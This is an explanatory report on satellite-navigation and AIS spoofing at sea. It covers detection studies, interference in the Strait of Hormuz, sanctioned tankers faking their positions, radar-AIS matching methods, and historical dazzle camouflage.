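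The first stage examines each ship separately. Software sorts the ship's reports by time and drops any ship that never moves more than half a kilometre. It then runs the Kalman filter and the three checks described earlier, on distance from the predicted position (5 km), speed (60 knots) and land. The filter restarts after any gap longer than seven minutes. The land check ignores a 1 km strip along the coast so that small errors in harbour don't trigger it.

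Suppose a ship is sailing at 15 knots. In one minute it covers

$$15 \times 1.852\ \text{km/h} \times \tfrac{1}{60}\ \text{h} \approx 0.46\ \text{km}$$

If its next report, one minute later, is 20 km away, the reported position is at least 19.5 km from the predicted one, almost four times the limit. The implied speed is 1,200 km/h, or about 650 knots. The report fails both checks, and it also fails the third if the new position is an airport.

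A single impossible report proves little, so the software opens an episode only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window are impossible. It closes the episode after two hours without an impossible report. This produced 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships, totalling 31,328 hours. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. Just over half of the affected ships had only one episode, but 8% had twenty or more.

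The second stage looks for ships whose reported positions went wrong together. For each episode, the software draws a line from the last believable position to the first believable one afterwards. Where lines from different ships cross, the episodes may have a common cause. The software forms a zone wherever at least five crossings lie close together, using a radius of 50 km because that is roughly how far a transmitter on land can reach a ship before the horizon blocks the signal. It classes ships whose errors don't coincide with any other ship's as faulty or self-spoofing, and some of these were sanctioned tankers.

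Of the 31 resulting zones, 14 had mostly false straight lines and 11 had mostly circles. Five had no clear shape, and in the last, off Gaza, ships' reported positions jumped to Queen Alia airport in Jordan. Raymaker and colleagues then graded each zone by the strength of the evidence for spoofing.

| Grade | Zones | Where | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corroborated | 13 | East Asian waters (6), Black Sea (4), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz | Distinctive pattern, plus outside reports |
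| Newly identified | 9 | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea | Distinctive pattern only |
| Suggestive | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic | Several ships affected, but a weaker pattern |

The crews are unlikely to have coordinated to report false positions. The typical zone contained ships of five types under 30 different flags, and 72% of the ships moved in the same false pattern. Bursts of spoofing off Gaza also coincided with escalations in the war, which suggests that air defences were the source.

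### How far to trust the 31 zones

Nobody has a verified list of spoofing events at sea to compare with these results, so no one can calculate how often the method is wrong. The reviewers accepted the paper but named this as a weakness. The closest substitute is a test on 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing. The method flagged fewer than 0.1% of ships at the typical port. Hamburg had the highest share at 0.8% (11 of 1,373 ships), which the team traced to several ships using one identity number.

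Across the ports, the first stage flagged 89 of some 90,600 ships, or about one in a thousand. At that rate it would wrongly flag about 360 of the 367,000 ships worldwide, compared with the 2,663 it did flag. The second stage should remove most of these errors, because unrelated faults rarely coincide. The test is slightly flawed, because Hong Kong, one of the 22 ports with no reported spoofing, is next to a zone where the study found corroborated spoofing.

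All 31 zones remained when the team varied the 5 km limit between 2 and 10 km. Raising the persistence rule from 70% to 90% left only 17. With smaller changes to the settings, the only zones that disappeared had 12 ships or fewer.

Some zones are better supported than others with the same grade. One "newly identified" zone is centred next to Baltiysk, the naval port of Kaliningrad. It has more support than its grade implies because, as *SeaSpoofFinder* notes, field observers had already reported interference there. The Gulf of Mexico zone has less support than its grade implies. On 31 December 2024 almost 200 ships there appeared to jump at the same moment, due north, south, east or west, some by thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues found the same event in public American data, which makes a fault at Spire unlikely. They suggest that the event may have been a local test, but a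 single antenna should make all the ships appear in the same place, and the cross-shaped pattern of jumps fits this poorly. The software behind *SeaSpoofFinder* discards jumps that run exactly along a line of latitude or longitude, because an error in one coordinate of a message can cause them.

Raymaker and colleagues call their counts a lower bound. Their rules miss displacements under 5 km, episodes shorter than half an hour, interference that corrupts only some of a ship's reports, and attacks on a single ship. The study doesn't cover jamming. In the Gulf of Mexico, 13 ships met the strict rule, while 1,196 had at least one impossible report. Some of the 31 zones may not be spoofing, so the safest figure is the 13 corroborated zones, which involved more than 1,000 ships.

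### The MSC Antonia

In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea off Jeddah. It was stuck for more than five weeks, and salvage and delay cost millions of dollars. Before the grounding, its AIS track had jumped to a perfectly straight line far from its real route.

Raymaker and colleagues found the same line in their data from the previous winter. On 21 January 2025 the bulk carrier *Charmous* suddenly appeared to sail along a straight path out from Port Sudan. At least 11 other ships within 50 km showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The latitude matched that of the *Antonia*'s false track to the fifth decimal place of a degree, which is about one metre. A chance match that close is very unlikely, so the same source was probably at work on both occasions, less than four months apart. (The paper gives the interval as five months.)

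This is good evidence that the false signal was there well before the accident, but weaker evidence about how the accident happened, because AIS data records the position the receiver computed, not which instruments the officers were watching. The cause of a June 2025 collision between the tanker *Front Eagle* and another tanker off the United Arab Emirates is also uncertain. The analysis company Windward reported that interference had made the *Front Eagle* appear to be in Iran before the collision, while the Emirati energy ministry blamed a navigational misjudgement.

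Raymaker and colleagues propose using such zones in a warning service, with risk maps that resemble weather charts. The Red Sea case supports the idea, but they identified the January line only afterwards. A live service would also have to decide how strong a warning a single event involving a dozen ships justifies, since zones of about that size are the first to disappear when the settings change.

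### Other detectors

Two other teams have also built detectors on the principle that interference affects neighbouring ships together. *SeaSpoofFinder* uses a public feed from shore stations. It keeps an event only if at least two ships within about 10 km of each other jump to positions within about 10 metres of each other, as expected when a single antenna sends the false signals. Between December 2025 and February 2026 it found repeated events around Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Murmansk, Haifa and the Black Sea ports of Sevastopol and Novorossiysk. In late December it also detected a rare episode, probably on the Moscow River.

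Its results also help separate false circles from real ones. The false circles near Kaliningrad were smooth, and several ships occupied the same one. Off Haifa the circles were uneven and usually belonged to a single ship, which suggests fishing or manoeuvring. The team suggests that some spoofers may choose patterns that resemble ordinary ship movements. Its rules are also sometimes wrong. Around Amsterdam they flagged a pattern that recurred daily and probably came from faulty data.

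Park, Cho and Son (2026), in *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring*, deal with such faults first. They analysed 966 million messages from 37,460 ships around South Korea in November and December 2024, when the South Korean military reported jamming. For a third of the ships, the data contained old positions with new timestamps, which look like sudden backward jumps. Their software removes these, along with cases where two ships share an identity number.

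Their method also searches for jamming, which the Georgia Tech study leaves out. A jammed ship may simply stop reporting its position, so the software looks for silences. It flags a gap between messages when it exceeds

$$T_{\text{th}} = \max\left(60\ \text{s},\; 3\,\tilde{T}\right)$$

where $\tilde{T}$ is that ship's own median interval under way. A ship that normally reports every 10 seconds raises a flag after a minute, and one that reports every 3 minutes after nine. Such gaps are very common, and 65% of all ships had at least one. The team then required several ships in the same area to fall silent together, while the network still received ships elsewhere. That left 98 events involving 340 ships. For false positions, the same narrowing went from 5,242 ships to 134, in 48 events.

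These 48 events averaged fewer than three ships each. The Georgia Tech study found no zone off South Korea, although the period it covered overlaps with that of the Korean events by about five weeks. The Korean events may have been too small and brief for the study's rules, or some may not have been interference. The military announcements lacked the times and places needed to check them one by one.

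None of the three detectors would have caught the yacht experiment. They need an impossible movement and more than one victim, but the yacht was alone and drifted at a believable rate. They would therefore also miss someone who discreetly misleads a single ship, and only instruments on board can reveal the error.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

In the Georgia Tech data, interference in the zone labelled "Strait of Hormuz" was already continuous more than a year before the war there, but the zone is centred on the coast near Abu Dhabi, about 260 km from the strait. By June 2025, crews in the strait itself sometimes had to steer by eye, according to Scientific American.

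On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and interference spread across the Gulf. On 10 March the tracking site MarineTraffic detected ships off the Emirate of Ras Al Khaimah that appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. It recognised the movements as false by comparing them with other traffic and with the ships' own reported headings (Schuler, 2026, *Electronic Fog of War*). Such tracks are harder to recognise as errors than a cluster of ships at a single point because they resemble real traffic. The energy-data company Kpler began filtering out false strait crossings and port calls.

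It is uncertain who was transmitting the false signals. In March, Humphreys was "quite certain" that it was Iran. In May, about 120 ships appeared in a circle an hour's drive inland from Abu Dhabi, apparently doing nearly 50 knots, days after the Emirates had used air defences against Iranian missiles and drones. In Insurance Journal's *Ships' Signals Go Haywire as Hormuz Strait Tensions Escalate* (2026), Mark Douglas of the tracking company Starboard Maritime Intelligence said that the Emirates and other Gulf states had probably switched on electronic defences. Both men could be right, since they were talking about different weeks, and the transmitter can't be located from AIS data. The ships' apparent speed in May was below the 60-knot limit and only their inland position was plainly impossible, so a detector needs several checks.

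The published numbers of affected ships are hard to reconcile. Scientific American reported thousands of vessels affected in the first two weeks of the war. Schuler cites the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval office that advises merchant ships, for more than 600 disruption events in 24 hours in March. Bethel and Daniel (2026), in *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem*, cite Windward's count of nearly a million jamming incidents on over 1,100 vessels in the first quarter. Daniel runs Windward, which sells this kind of analysis, and Bethel's firm invests in the sector, as both disclose. That is about 900 incidents per ship, so an "incident" must be much smaller than an attack. In November, Harding (2026), in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills*, reported up to 1,000 affected ships a day. All the sources describe widespread interference, but they count different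 things, so their figures can't show whether it grew or shrank over the year.

Attackers also placed false AIS echoes near a ship's intended course to make its crew change course or speed to the attackers' advantage, according to BIMCO's *Safe Management of Vessel Transit through the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), guidance from a shipowners' association and its partners. The ship's own position may still be correct. Radar shows no echo where the false ship is supposed to be, so the guidance tells crews to put radar and eyesight first. This gets harder in heavier traffic, and the guidance advises ships to delay entry when more than 60 targets are within 12 nautical miles.

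Many crews responded by switching AIS off. On 21 April, Windward counted 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, of which 74 were transmitting. BIMCO acknowledges in its guidance that an active transponder may help an attacker choose a target, and asks ships that go silent to report their positions to naval offices every two hours. During a truce in June, Soon and Longley (2026) reported in *Ships Told They Can Use South Hormuz Route With Signals On* that ships could consider the southern route at any hour with their signals on. The truce ended on 8 July. In November, JMIC (2026) warned that attacks and radio challenges by Iran's Revolutionary Guards continued, "particularly for AIS-on vessels", which put ships at greater risk if they followed the normal safety rule of keeping AIS on.

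AIS became a poor measure of traffic as a result. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that receives merchant ships' reports in the region, used AIS alone to count 39 complete transits of the strait in the week to 7 August, about 4% of the pre-war average. In late September JMIC reported that independent tracking data showed single-digit numbers of transits, while US Navy data averaged about 30 a day. By mid-November tracking showed single to low double digits a day, and about 34 ships a day crossed with American assistance, against 138 a day in 2025. The November tracking figure covers only ships that crossed without American help, so the two should be added together, and the tracking data alone would have missed most of the traffic.

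The same lack of AIS signals undermines software that compares radar images with AIS. This software commonly treats a ship that appears on radar but not in AIS as suspicious. Off Bandar Abbas, that rule would have flagged three in four ships, including any whose crews were only trying to avoid a missile. Spoofing can also mislabel radar training images, as invented tracks do, and it leaves the spoofed ship's own image unlabelled.

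Iran announced on 10 November that it had struck equipment that helps ships navigate on Didamar, an Omani island in the strait. Reuters confirmed the attack with three people, who did not describe the damage (*Iran Attacks Shipping Navigation Systems on Oman's Didamar Island, Sources Say*, 2026). Also in November, tracking sites showed a nonexistent Iranian tanker that seemed to pass the American blockade. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), its name translates as "Line Breaker", and it had no permanent ship number or earlier voyages.

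### What crews can do without a trusted signal

BIMCO's guidance for Hormuz assumes that satellite navigation will be unusable for the whole passage. It recommends that the crew practise losing the signal before departure and choose landmarks on the chart in advance. During the passage, they measure the distance and bearing of those landmarks by radar at least every six minutes, in which time a ship at 15 knots covers 2.8 km. Between these fixes, they estimate the position from compass, speed and time, and compare the depth under the keel with the chart. These methods don't depend on satellites, so a false signal cannot corrupt them all at once.

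The crew also has to recognise which kind of interference it faces, because spoofing sets off fewer alarms. The guidance lists these signs:

| On the bridge | Spoofing | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Believable but wrong | Missing or frozen |
| Satellites received | Normal number | Few or none |
| Alarms | Often none | "No fix" or "position lost" |
| Radar image laid over the chart | Out of line with the coast | Missing or unreliable |
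| Ship's own AIS position | Wrong position sent out | Missing or marked invalid |

This method is old and sound, but it takes trained people and time, and BIMCO's guidance lists fatigue and stress as separate risks. Harding reported that by November shipping companies were retraining crews in traditional navigation. Radar navigation also depends on fixed objects ashore, and the attack on Didamar showed that an opponent can attack these too.

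Signals from a single spoofing transmitter all arrive from the same direction, while real satellite signals arrive from across the sky. An antenna with several elements can detect the spoofer's direction and suppress whatever comes from it. BIMCO's guidance recommends that owners consider such antennas where they are available.

Authentication is a more fundamental remedy, since it lets a receiver check that a message came from the real satellite system. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered this service free of charge since July 2025 under the name OSNMA. Each satellite sends its navigation message $m_j$ with a short code, and releases the secret key $K_j$ behind that code about half a minute later:

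$$\text{code}_j = \mathrm{MAC}(K_j,\, m_j), \qquad K_{j-1} = H(K_j)$$

The function MAC computes the code from the key and the message. The function $H$ is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The receiver applies $H$ to the new key and checks that the result is the previous, trusted key. It then recomputes the code. A forger cannot produce the right code before the key is public, and afterwards the receiver no longer accepts messages that use that key. The first key in the chain carries a digital signature.

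The scheme has two limits. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock that the spoofer cannot reset, or it may accept an old message as new. The code also protects only the content of the message, not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver needs to calculate its position. The United States is less far along. In August 2025 it launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, to test a comparable method for GPS.

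The main obstacle is the age of the receivers on board. Humphreys estimates that marine equipment is about 15 years out of date, and some of it receives only GPS on a single frequency, whereas a phone can use four satellite systems. Replacing it across large fleets is slow and expensive. Authenticated AIS messages, like those tested at Felixstowe, would not help, because a ship receiving false satellite signals would unknowingly sign a false position.

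Some researchers want to navigate by signals not designed for navigation. Zak Kassas of Ohio State University uses signals from mobile-phone masts and communication satellites, which are stronger than GPS and spread over many more frequencies. In an American military exercise in the Mojave Desert, his team drove a vehicle for nearly five kilometres under deliberate jamming, with an error of a couple of metres. The test took place on land, within reach of phone masts. A ship in open water would depend mostly on the satellites.

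Insurance slows even simple improvements. A crew could put a tablet with a better satellite chip on the bridge, but Humphreys says that if the ship then had a collision, the insurer would probably refuse to pay because it had not approved the device.

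## Tankers that falsify their own positions

Sanctions on Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil give tanker operators a reason to hide where they load. Much of this trade depends on the "shadow fleet", older tankers with unclear owners that often lack standard inspections and insurance. Some of their crews self-spoof, meaning they make the ship broadcast a false position although its receiver has the right one. Methods for detecting regional interference exclude these ships from their data. Analysts therefore check the tankers' broadcast positions against satellite images, one ship at a time, and the results are the best public record of the long contest between deceivers and automated detection.

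### Why not switch the transponder off?

Raymaker and colleagues point out that insurers, ports and the societies that certify ships routinely treat a gap in AIS reports as a sign of illegal trade, and a tanker cannot operate for long without insurance and port access. CIL (2025), a guide from the National University of Singapore, describes software that finds these gaps and uses them to suggest where a tanker may have met another ship.

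A tanker that broadcasts a false position avoids the gap in its track that switching off AIS would leave. The deception is aimed at insurers, oil traders and regulators who follow the ship on a screen, since a harbour master can see where it is. It can also mislead the operator's own business partners. The law firm HFW gives the example of a shipowner who takes on "Iraqi" oil from a storage vessel, unaware that the vessel loaded it in Iran while its AIS showed it off Iraq.

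Some operators both stop transmitting and falsify their positions. In April 2023 the *New Konk*, a tanker linked to North Korea, stopped transmitting on AIS in the East China Sea. Ten days later it reappeared on AIS off southern China, but satellite images showed that it had never left its original location (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026, *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet*).

### Matching radar images with AIS reports

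The main automated check compares AIS reports with satellite radar images. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) developed a method for matching the two to count tuna-fishing boats. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) extended it to coastal waters worldwide, using Sentinel-1 images.

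The software begins by finding ships in the image. The brightness of the sea varies with the wind and waves, so it compares each pixel with the water around it and flags the pixel if

$$x > \mu + n\,\sigma$$

where $x$ is the pixel's brightness, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding water, and $n$ is a threshold that the team set between 14 and 24 depending on the satellite and the period. A neural network then looks at a small tile around each flagged spot, rejects false alarms and estimates the ship's length, with a typical error of about 22 metres.

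Next, the software estimates where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite passed, since the nearest AIS report may have been sent minutes or hours before or after the image was taken. The team used a year of AIS data to build 1,296 maps of where ships of a given class and speed tend to be after a given interval. The software combines the map for the last report before the image with the map for the first report after it to calculate the probability that the ship was at each possible point.

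Each possible pairing of a broadcasting ship with a radar detection then gets a score:

$$\text{score} = p \times L_{\text{detect}} \times L_{\text{match}}$$

$p$ is the probability that the ship was at the detected spot, and $L_{\text{detect}}$ is the probability that the ship was inside the image and that the radar would detect it, given its size and its distance from neighbouring vessels. $L_{\text{match}}$ falls when the ship's recorded length differs from the length measured by radar, so a 20-metre boat will rarely be matched to the echo of a 300-metre tanker. The software accepts the highest-scoring pair, removes both from the pool and repeats until the scores drop below a cut-off. The team chose the cut-off that produced 17 million matches because it expected the radar to have detected 17 million broadcasting ships. This makes the total about right, but individual matches can still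 be wrong.

The ships and reports left over at the end are the interesting ones, though neither kind proves deception.

| Left over | Possible deception | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| A ship on radar without an AIS report | The crew switched AIS off, or is reporting a position elsewhere | The ship is exempt; receivers missed its signal; the echo is not a ship |
| An AIS report without a ship on radar | The position is false, or no ship was broadcasting | The ship is too small to see or too close to another; the estimated position is wrong |

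A self-spoofing tanker leaves one of each, often hundreds of miles apart, and nothing in the radar data connects them.

The radar detects more than 90% of ships 50 metres or longer. If 10,000 such ships all reported their true positions, one pass over each could still produce up to 1,000 false alarms. Requiring three misses in a row would cut that to about 10, provided the misses were independent. SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch apply a similar rule, looking for ships over 80 metres that the radar repeatedly misses.

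The method detects small ships less reliably, and the team tuned it to find 60% of those between 15 and 20 metres. It also misses more ships when they are within a kilometre of each other. *Nature*'s map leaves out the first kilometre from shore, where rocks and badly mapped coastlines cause false alarms, and that strip includes many of the quays where tankers load. Each Sentinel-1 satellite repeats its track every 12 days, so a pair covers most coasts about every six days, and a tanker can call at a port between passes. The satellites never image most of the open ocean.

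### How many ships are missing from public tracking

Paolo and colleagues applied the method to images from 2017 to 2021 that covered more than 15% of the ocean, an area with over three-quarters of industrial activity at sea. The software found 23.1 million vessels and compared them with 53 billion AIS positions. On average, about 63,300 vessels were present at any moment, and about 30,000 of them had no matching AIS report.

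A second network classified vessels as fishing or non-fishing using their length and surroundings, such as water depth, distance from port and usual traffic. It was right for 90.5% of vessels with known identities. Its results for untracked vessels depended on how common the team assumed fishing vessels to be. When they assumed two fishing vessels for every other vessel, 77% of the untracked vessels were classified as fishing, and when they reversed the ratio, 63% were. The study therefore reports ranges, with 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels and 21–30% of transport and energy vessels missing from public tracking.

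These figures do not measure deception. International AIS rules exempt fishing vessels, as Kroodsma and colleagues note, and national rules vary. Most of the untracked transport and energy vessels were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly, so many may have been broadcasting normally. On every other continent, the untracked share was below 20%. The figures also combine ships that broadcast nothing with tankers that broadcast false positions, since both appear untracked at their real locations. Nautilus' *How Illegal Fishing Ships Hide* (2024) attributes nearly all the missing traffic to switched-off transponders.

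Later work adds ways to interpret an unmatched ship. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates a ship's class and tonnage from its radar image, because tonnage helps determine whether the ship has to broadcast. No public collection of radar images lists ships' tonnages, so the team combined separate datasets. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) describes a system that combines several kinds of satellite image with ships' tracks. It handles AIS gaps but not spoofing, and several of its benchmarks are unfinished. Its designers want it to list every candidate when several AIS ships fit one radar detection, and to send alerts to a person instead of triggering enforcement.

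Satellites can also locate a ship by its other radio emissions, including navigation radar. Quartz reports that this exposed the tanker *Symphony 3*, which reported slow progress up the African coast while it was crossing the Atlantic to a Venezuelan oil terminal. A European radar image confirmed its real position. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) studies how to match these detections with AIS reports.

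### Four tankers in the Black Sea

Between January and May 2023, the automated radar check flagged four tankers, each about 180 metres long: the *Ginza*, *Tivy Gold*, *Katsuyama* and *Loura B*. For weeks at a time they reported positions in the western Black Sea, mostly off Bulgaria and Romania, where radar images showed no ship. Bergman (2023) investigated them for SkyTruth.

The *Tivy Gold* was missing from eleven radar images over two periods totalling 34 days. If the radar misses a ship of that size at most one time in ten, and the misses are independent, the chance of eleven misses is at most

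$$0.1^{11} = 10^{-11}$$

The misses may not have been fully independent, since the same matching fault could have caused more than one. But the radar detected the tanker normally before, between and after the two periods, so a persistent fault is unlikely.

Shore antennas provided the second piece of evidence, because 99% of the AIS messages they receive come from within 50 nautical miles. An antenna at Kerch, about 400 miles from the reported positions, was picking up the *Ginza* and the *Tivy Gold*. Such impossible distances had suggested that the invented warships sent no radio signal, but these tankers were transmitting, and the antenna showed roughly where they were. Analysts searched the docks and anchorages within range and found a tanker closely resembling the *Ginza* at the Russian port of Taman on 9–11 February. An antenna at Novorossiysk exposed the *Loura B* in the same way. No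 antenna helped with the *Katsuyama*, and its location for most of the month remains unknown.

The tracks also looked wrong because they repeated identical segments and showed no drift in ships supposedly at anchor. On 25 March the *Tivy Gold*'s reported position jumped from a line of false positions near Bulgaria to the dock at Taman, where the ship really was, and two days later it jumped back. Bergman suggests that the ship's spoofing software failed or that the port required a genuine signal.

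The evidence that the positions were false is strong, but Bergman was not sure why the operators hid the visits. The *Ginza*, the *Tivy Gold* and the *Katsuyama* all used a berth for exporting sunflower oil, and port records show that the *Katsuyama* delivered 34,500 tonnes of it to India. Only the *Loura B* is likely to have loaded fuel.

### The Hyperion and the estimate of 16 to 215 ships

The evidence against the tanker *Hyperion* comes only from AIS. In the winter of 2024–25 it carried crude oil from Russia's Pacific ports to China, and its reported positions formed circles on land near Vladivostok. Other ships on the same route showed no such errors, so Raymaker and colleagues ruled out regional interference and concluded that the crew was probably responsible. The false positions appeared only near ports, where they would make the ship's visits harder to track remotely. The United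 States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and others sanctioned the ship between January and July 2025.

Self-spoofing is a reasonable explanation, but a false track that circles on land would not convincingly hide a tanker's location, and a faulty receiver, like self-spoofing, would affect only one ship. A radar image of the port approaches could have helped settle the question.

Raymaker and colleagues also compared their flagged ships with sanctions lists and found between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels that were probably falsifying their positions. The lower figure comes from the study's strict rule, and the upper one includes ships with only a single impossible report, which could easily be a fault. Other ships were also using some of the identity numbers, so it was not always clear whether a sanctioned ship was hiding or another ship was impersonating it. According to HFW, this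 kind of identity fraud has led the US sanctions office to target innocent ships by mistake.

The true number could also be higher than 215, because the rules miss believable false tracks and the estimate leaves out tankers that no government has sanctioned yet. Lloyd's List's *Sea of Japan latest spoofing spot for tankers moving Russian oil* counted eleven incidents in the Sea of Japan since December 2024, all involving unsanctioned tankers.

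### The Skipper

On 10 December 2025 the US Coast Guard boarded the *Skipper*, a 333-metre tanker, off Venezuela. American officials said the ship was stateless because it had falsely claimed Guyana's flag, and that it was under sanctions as part of a network financing Hezbollah and Iran's Quds Force. SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* identified three episodes of false positions in 2025, but attributed only two of them to the operators.

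| Dates in 2025 | What AIS showed | Evidence | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 July, for 33 minutes | Circles at an oil terminal near Bidkhun, Iran | A sudden jump into a circling pattern | Outside interference with satellite navigation |
| 5–9 July | A voyage towards Iraqi waters | Empty sea on radar on 6 July; a sighting at Iran's Kharg Island oil terminal on 8 July | The ship's operators |
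| 27 October–8 December | Drifting off Guyana | Optical satellite images; a picture of the ship at Venezuela's Jose oil terminal on 18 November | The ship's operators |

The operators probably began falsifying the track a few hours after the outside interference ended. A detector that treated the two as one episode would have wrongly attributed either the interference to the crew or the crew's deception to the interference. The radar evidence for the July voyage is a single image, but a tanker this long should show up clearly on radar. The sighting at Kharg Island came from a separate source, the tracking company TankerTrackers.com.

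American officials had not disclosed how they found the ship when Scientific American's *How Dark-Fleet Ships Use A Digital Trick to Disappear* appeared that week. SkyTruth did its analysis after the boarding. The case is good evidence that outsiders can expose a false track afterwards, but it is unclear whether such methods led to the seizure.

### How each side has changed its behaviour

According to Nautilus, fishing captains at first had no reason to think anyone was watching their AIS tracks. After Global Fishing Watch began mapping them, the conservation group Oceana found vessels that had switched their transponders off for days, and two Spanish ships received fines. In late 2022 Bergman exposed a Russian tanker whose AIS track placed it nearly 10 miles from another tanker near Malta when the two were almost touching. Automated radar checks followed. These events are weak evidence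 of an arms race in which the same people changed their methods because of the monitoring, since the ships that switched off their transponders were mostly fishing vessels and those that sent false positions were tankers.

In 2026, Turkish authorities required ships in the Bosporus to report their positions. In response, some tankers briefly sent their real positions while continuing to broadcast false ones. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026) reports that on 27 August the tanker *Pirop* appeared both near the Bosporus and about 800 kilometres away. The double signal satisfies the local authority, but software can easily detect it.

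Lloyd's List Intelligence, a shipping-data company, and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned tankers using identical devices to send false positions. Six of them appeared to be in two places at once. The false positions all froze at 08:13 UTC, according to h.ua's *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026), a Ukrainian report. This is good evidence of shared equipment, and it suggests but doesn't prove central organisation. Bergman had written in May 2023 that an anchored ship whose position never drifts is probably sending false data, yet three years later these tankers were still repeating identical coordinates. Their operators may not have known that this could expose them, or may have thought that the people they wanted to mislead would not check.

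Analysts plausibly infer that the tankers are now also hiding from Ukrainian drones. Ukraine said in September that it had attacked more than 300 Russian vessels in 11 weeks, and h.ua reports that most of the 12 tankers carry protective nets or metal structures.

Other tankers have broadcast a different ship's identity. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Waters* (2026) describes a tanker carrying Russian oil that passed close to a fishing vessel, after which each appeared on AIS as the other. The length comparison in the matching method should catch this when a satellite passes overhead, because the tanker's radar echo would be too long for a fishing vessel.

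Tankers change flags in response to seizures more than to detection. Two weeks after the *Skipper* boarding, the *Hyperion* switched from Gambia's flag to Russia's, and gCaptain reported that analysts expected others to follow. More than 80 vessels moved to the Russian flag between July and September 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russian 'Dark Fleet' Exploits AIS to Evade Sanctions* (2026). But almost all of the 12 tankers with identical devices had switched to the Russian flag within the previous year, so switching flags has not replaced falsifying positions.

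Tanker trackers have mainly tried to see more ships more often. TankerTrackers.com has built a visual search engine that identifies individual tankers from images, and the data company Kpler agreed in October to add daily Airbus satellite images (Schuler, 2026, *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal*). Daily images would shorten the gaps between radar passes, although clouds can still block optical images. The share of false tracks these tools catch is unknown, because the public record contains only those that someone noticed. An analyst at the maritime-intelligence company SynMax told Lloyd's List that sophisticated spoofing "can appear completely normal, even to the trained eye".

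## Painted warships and imitation submarines in the Black Sea

A false AIS report does little to hide a warship moored in a naval port, because satellites photograph the port regularly, but the crew can still change how the ship looks. Since 2023 the Russian navy has repainted warships in the Black Sea, drawn ships on quays and built part of an imitation submarine. Navies were using paint to mislead attackers more than a century ago, and researchers have measured how well the First World War paint schemes worked.

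### Dazzle painting in the First World War

A German submarine had to aim its torpedo at where the target would be when the torpedo arrived. At 35 knots a torpedo took about 56 seconds to run 1,000 metres, and in that time a ship doing 20 knots covered about 570 metres. The submarine's captain therefore had to estimate the target's speed and course through a periscope.

In 1917 the British artist Norman Wilkinson proposed using paint to make these estimates less accurate. He thought that paint could not hide a ship at sea, where light and weather keep changing, but that strong contrasts of colour and shape could mislead the attacker about its size and course. By the end of the war, more than 4,000 merchant ships and about 400 warships had been painted this way, which became known as dazzle painting.

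The evidence on dazzle at the time was poor. *Shape recognition for ships*, by Bekers, De Meyer and Strobbe, describes a British committee of September 1918 that found no case in which dazzle had changed the outcome of a torpedo attack, although it thought the paint made crews more confident. The Americans pointed out that submarines had sunk only 1% of their painted ships, but did not compare this with unpainted ones. Convoys came into use at about the same time, so the effects of paint and convoys can't be separated in the loss figures.

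Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the first quantitative experiment in 1919. His observers looked through a periscope at painted model ships and set a dial to the direction each seemed to be sailing. He reported errors of up to about 60° for the painted models and almost none for plain grey and black ones.

Meese and Strong (2025) reanalysed Blodgett's tables in *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*. They removed 40 of the 288 results, mostly because of wrong subtractions or errors of more than 90°. Blodgett had also ignored the direction of each error when averaging, so errors in opposite directions added up instead of cancelling. With the directions restored, the results showed that observers tended to see ships as sailing parallel to the horizon, whatever their paint. The painted pattern also made the bow seem to turn slightly away from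 the observer, because its shapes shrank towards the bow as if with distance.

For a ship partly approaching the observer, both effects push the estimate the same way. For a ship partly moving away, they work against each other. With $h$ for the horizon effect and $w$ for the twist, the average errors were

$$h + w = 31.4^\circ \ \text{(approaching)}, \qquad h - w = 18.0^\circ \ \text{(moving away)}$$

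which gives $h \approx 24.7^\circ$ and $w \approx 6.7^\circ$. The paint therefore caused only the smaller effect, and on ships that were moving away it made the observer's estimate more accurate. The twist is probably real, since it had the same sign in all 12 of Blodgett's designs, which would happen by chance once in 4,096 times.

Blodgett's result for plain ships was the weak point, because he did not record who had judged them or under what conditions. Meese and Strong edited his photographs to replace the dazzle with grey and showed both versions to 16 people. The horizon effect was 19.4° with or without dazzle, and the dazzle added about 3° of twist.

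Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, had already found the same two effects with a computer model of the liner *Mauretania* in six paint schemes, one of them plain grey. They then used the measured errors to simulate torpedo attacks from 500 to 1,000 metres. Dazzle gave little or no benefit over grey, except to a fast ship facing an experienced observer. People with more years of sailing showed a smaller horizon effect, so the twist mattered more for them. Meese worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but Blodgett collected his data a century before anyone had described the horizon effect. Both studies measured errors in judging course, although dazzle may also have made it harder to recognise the type of ship.

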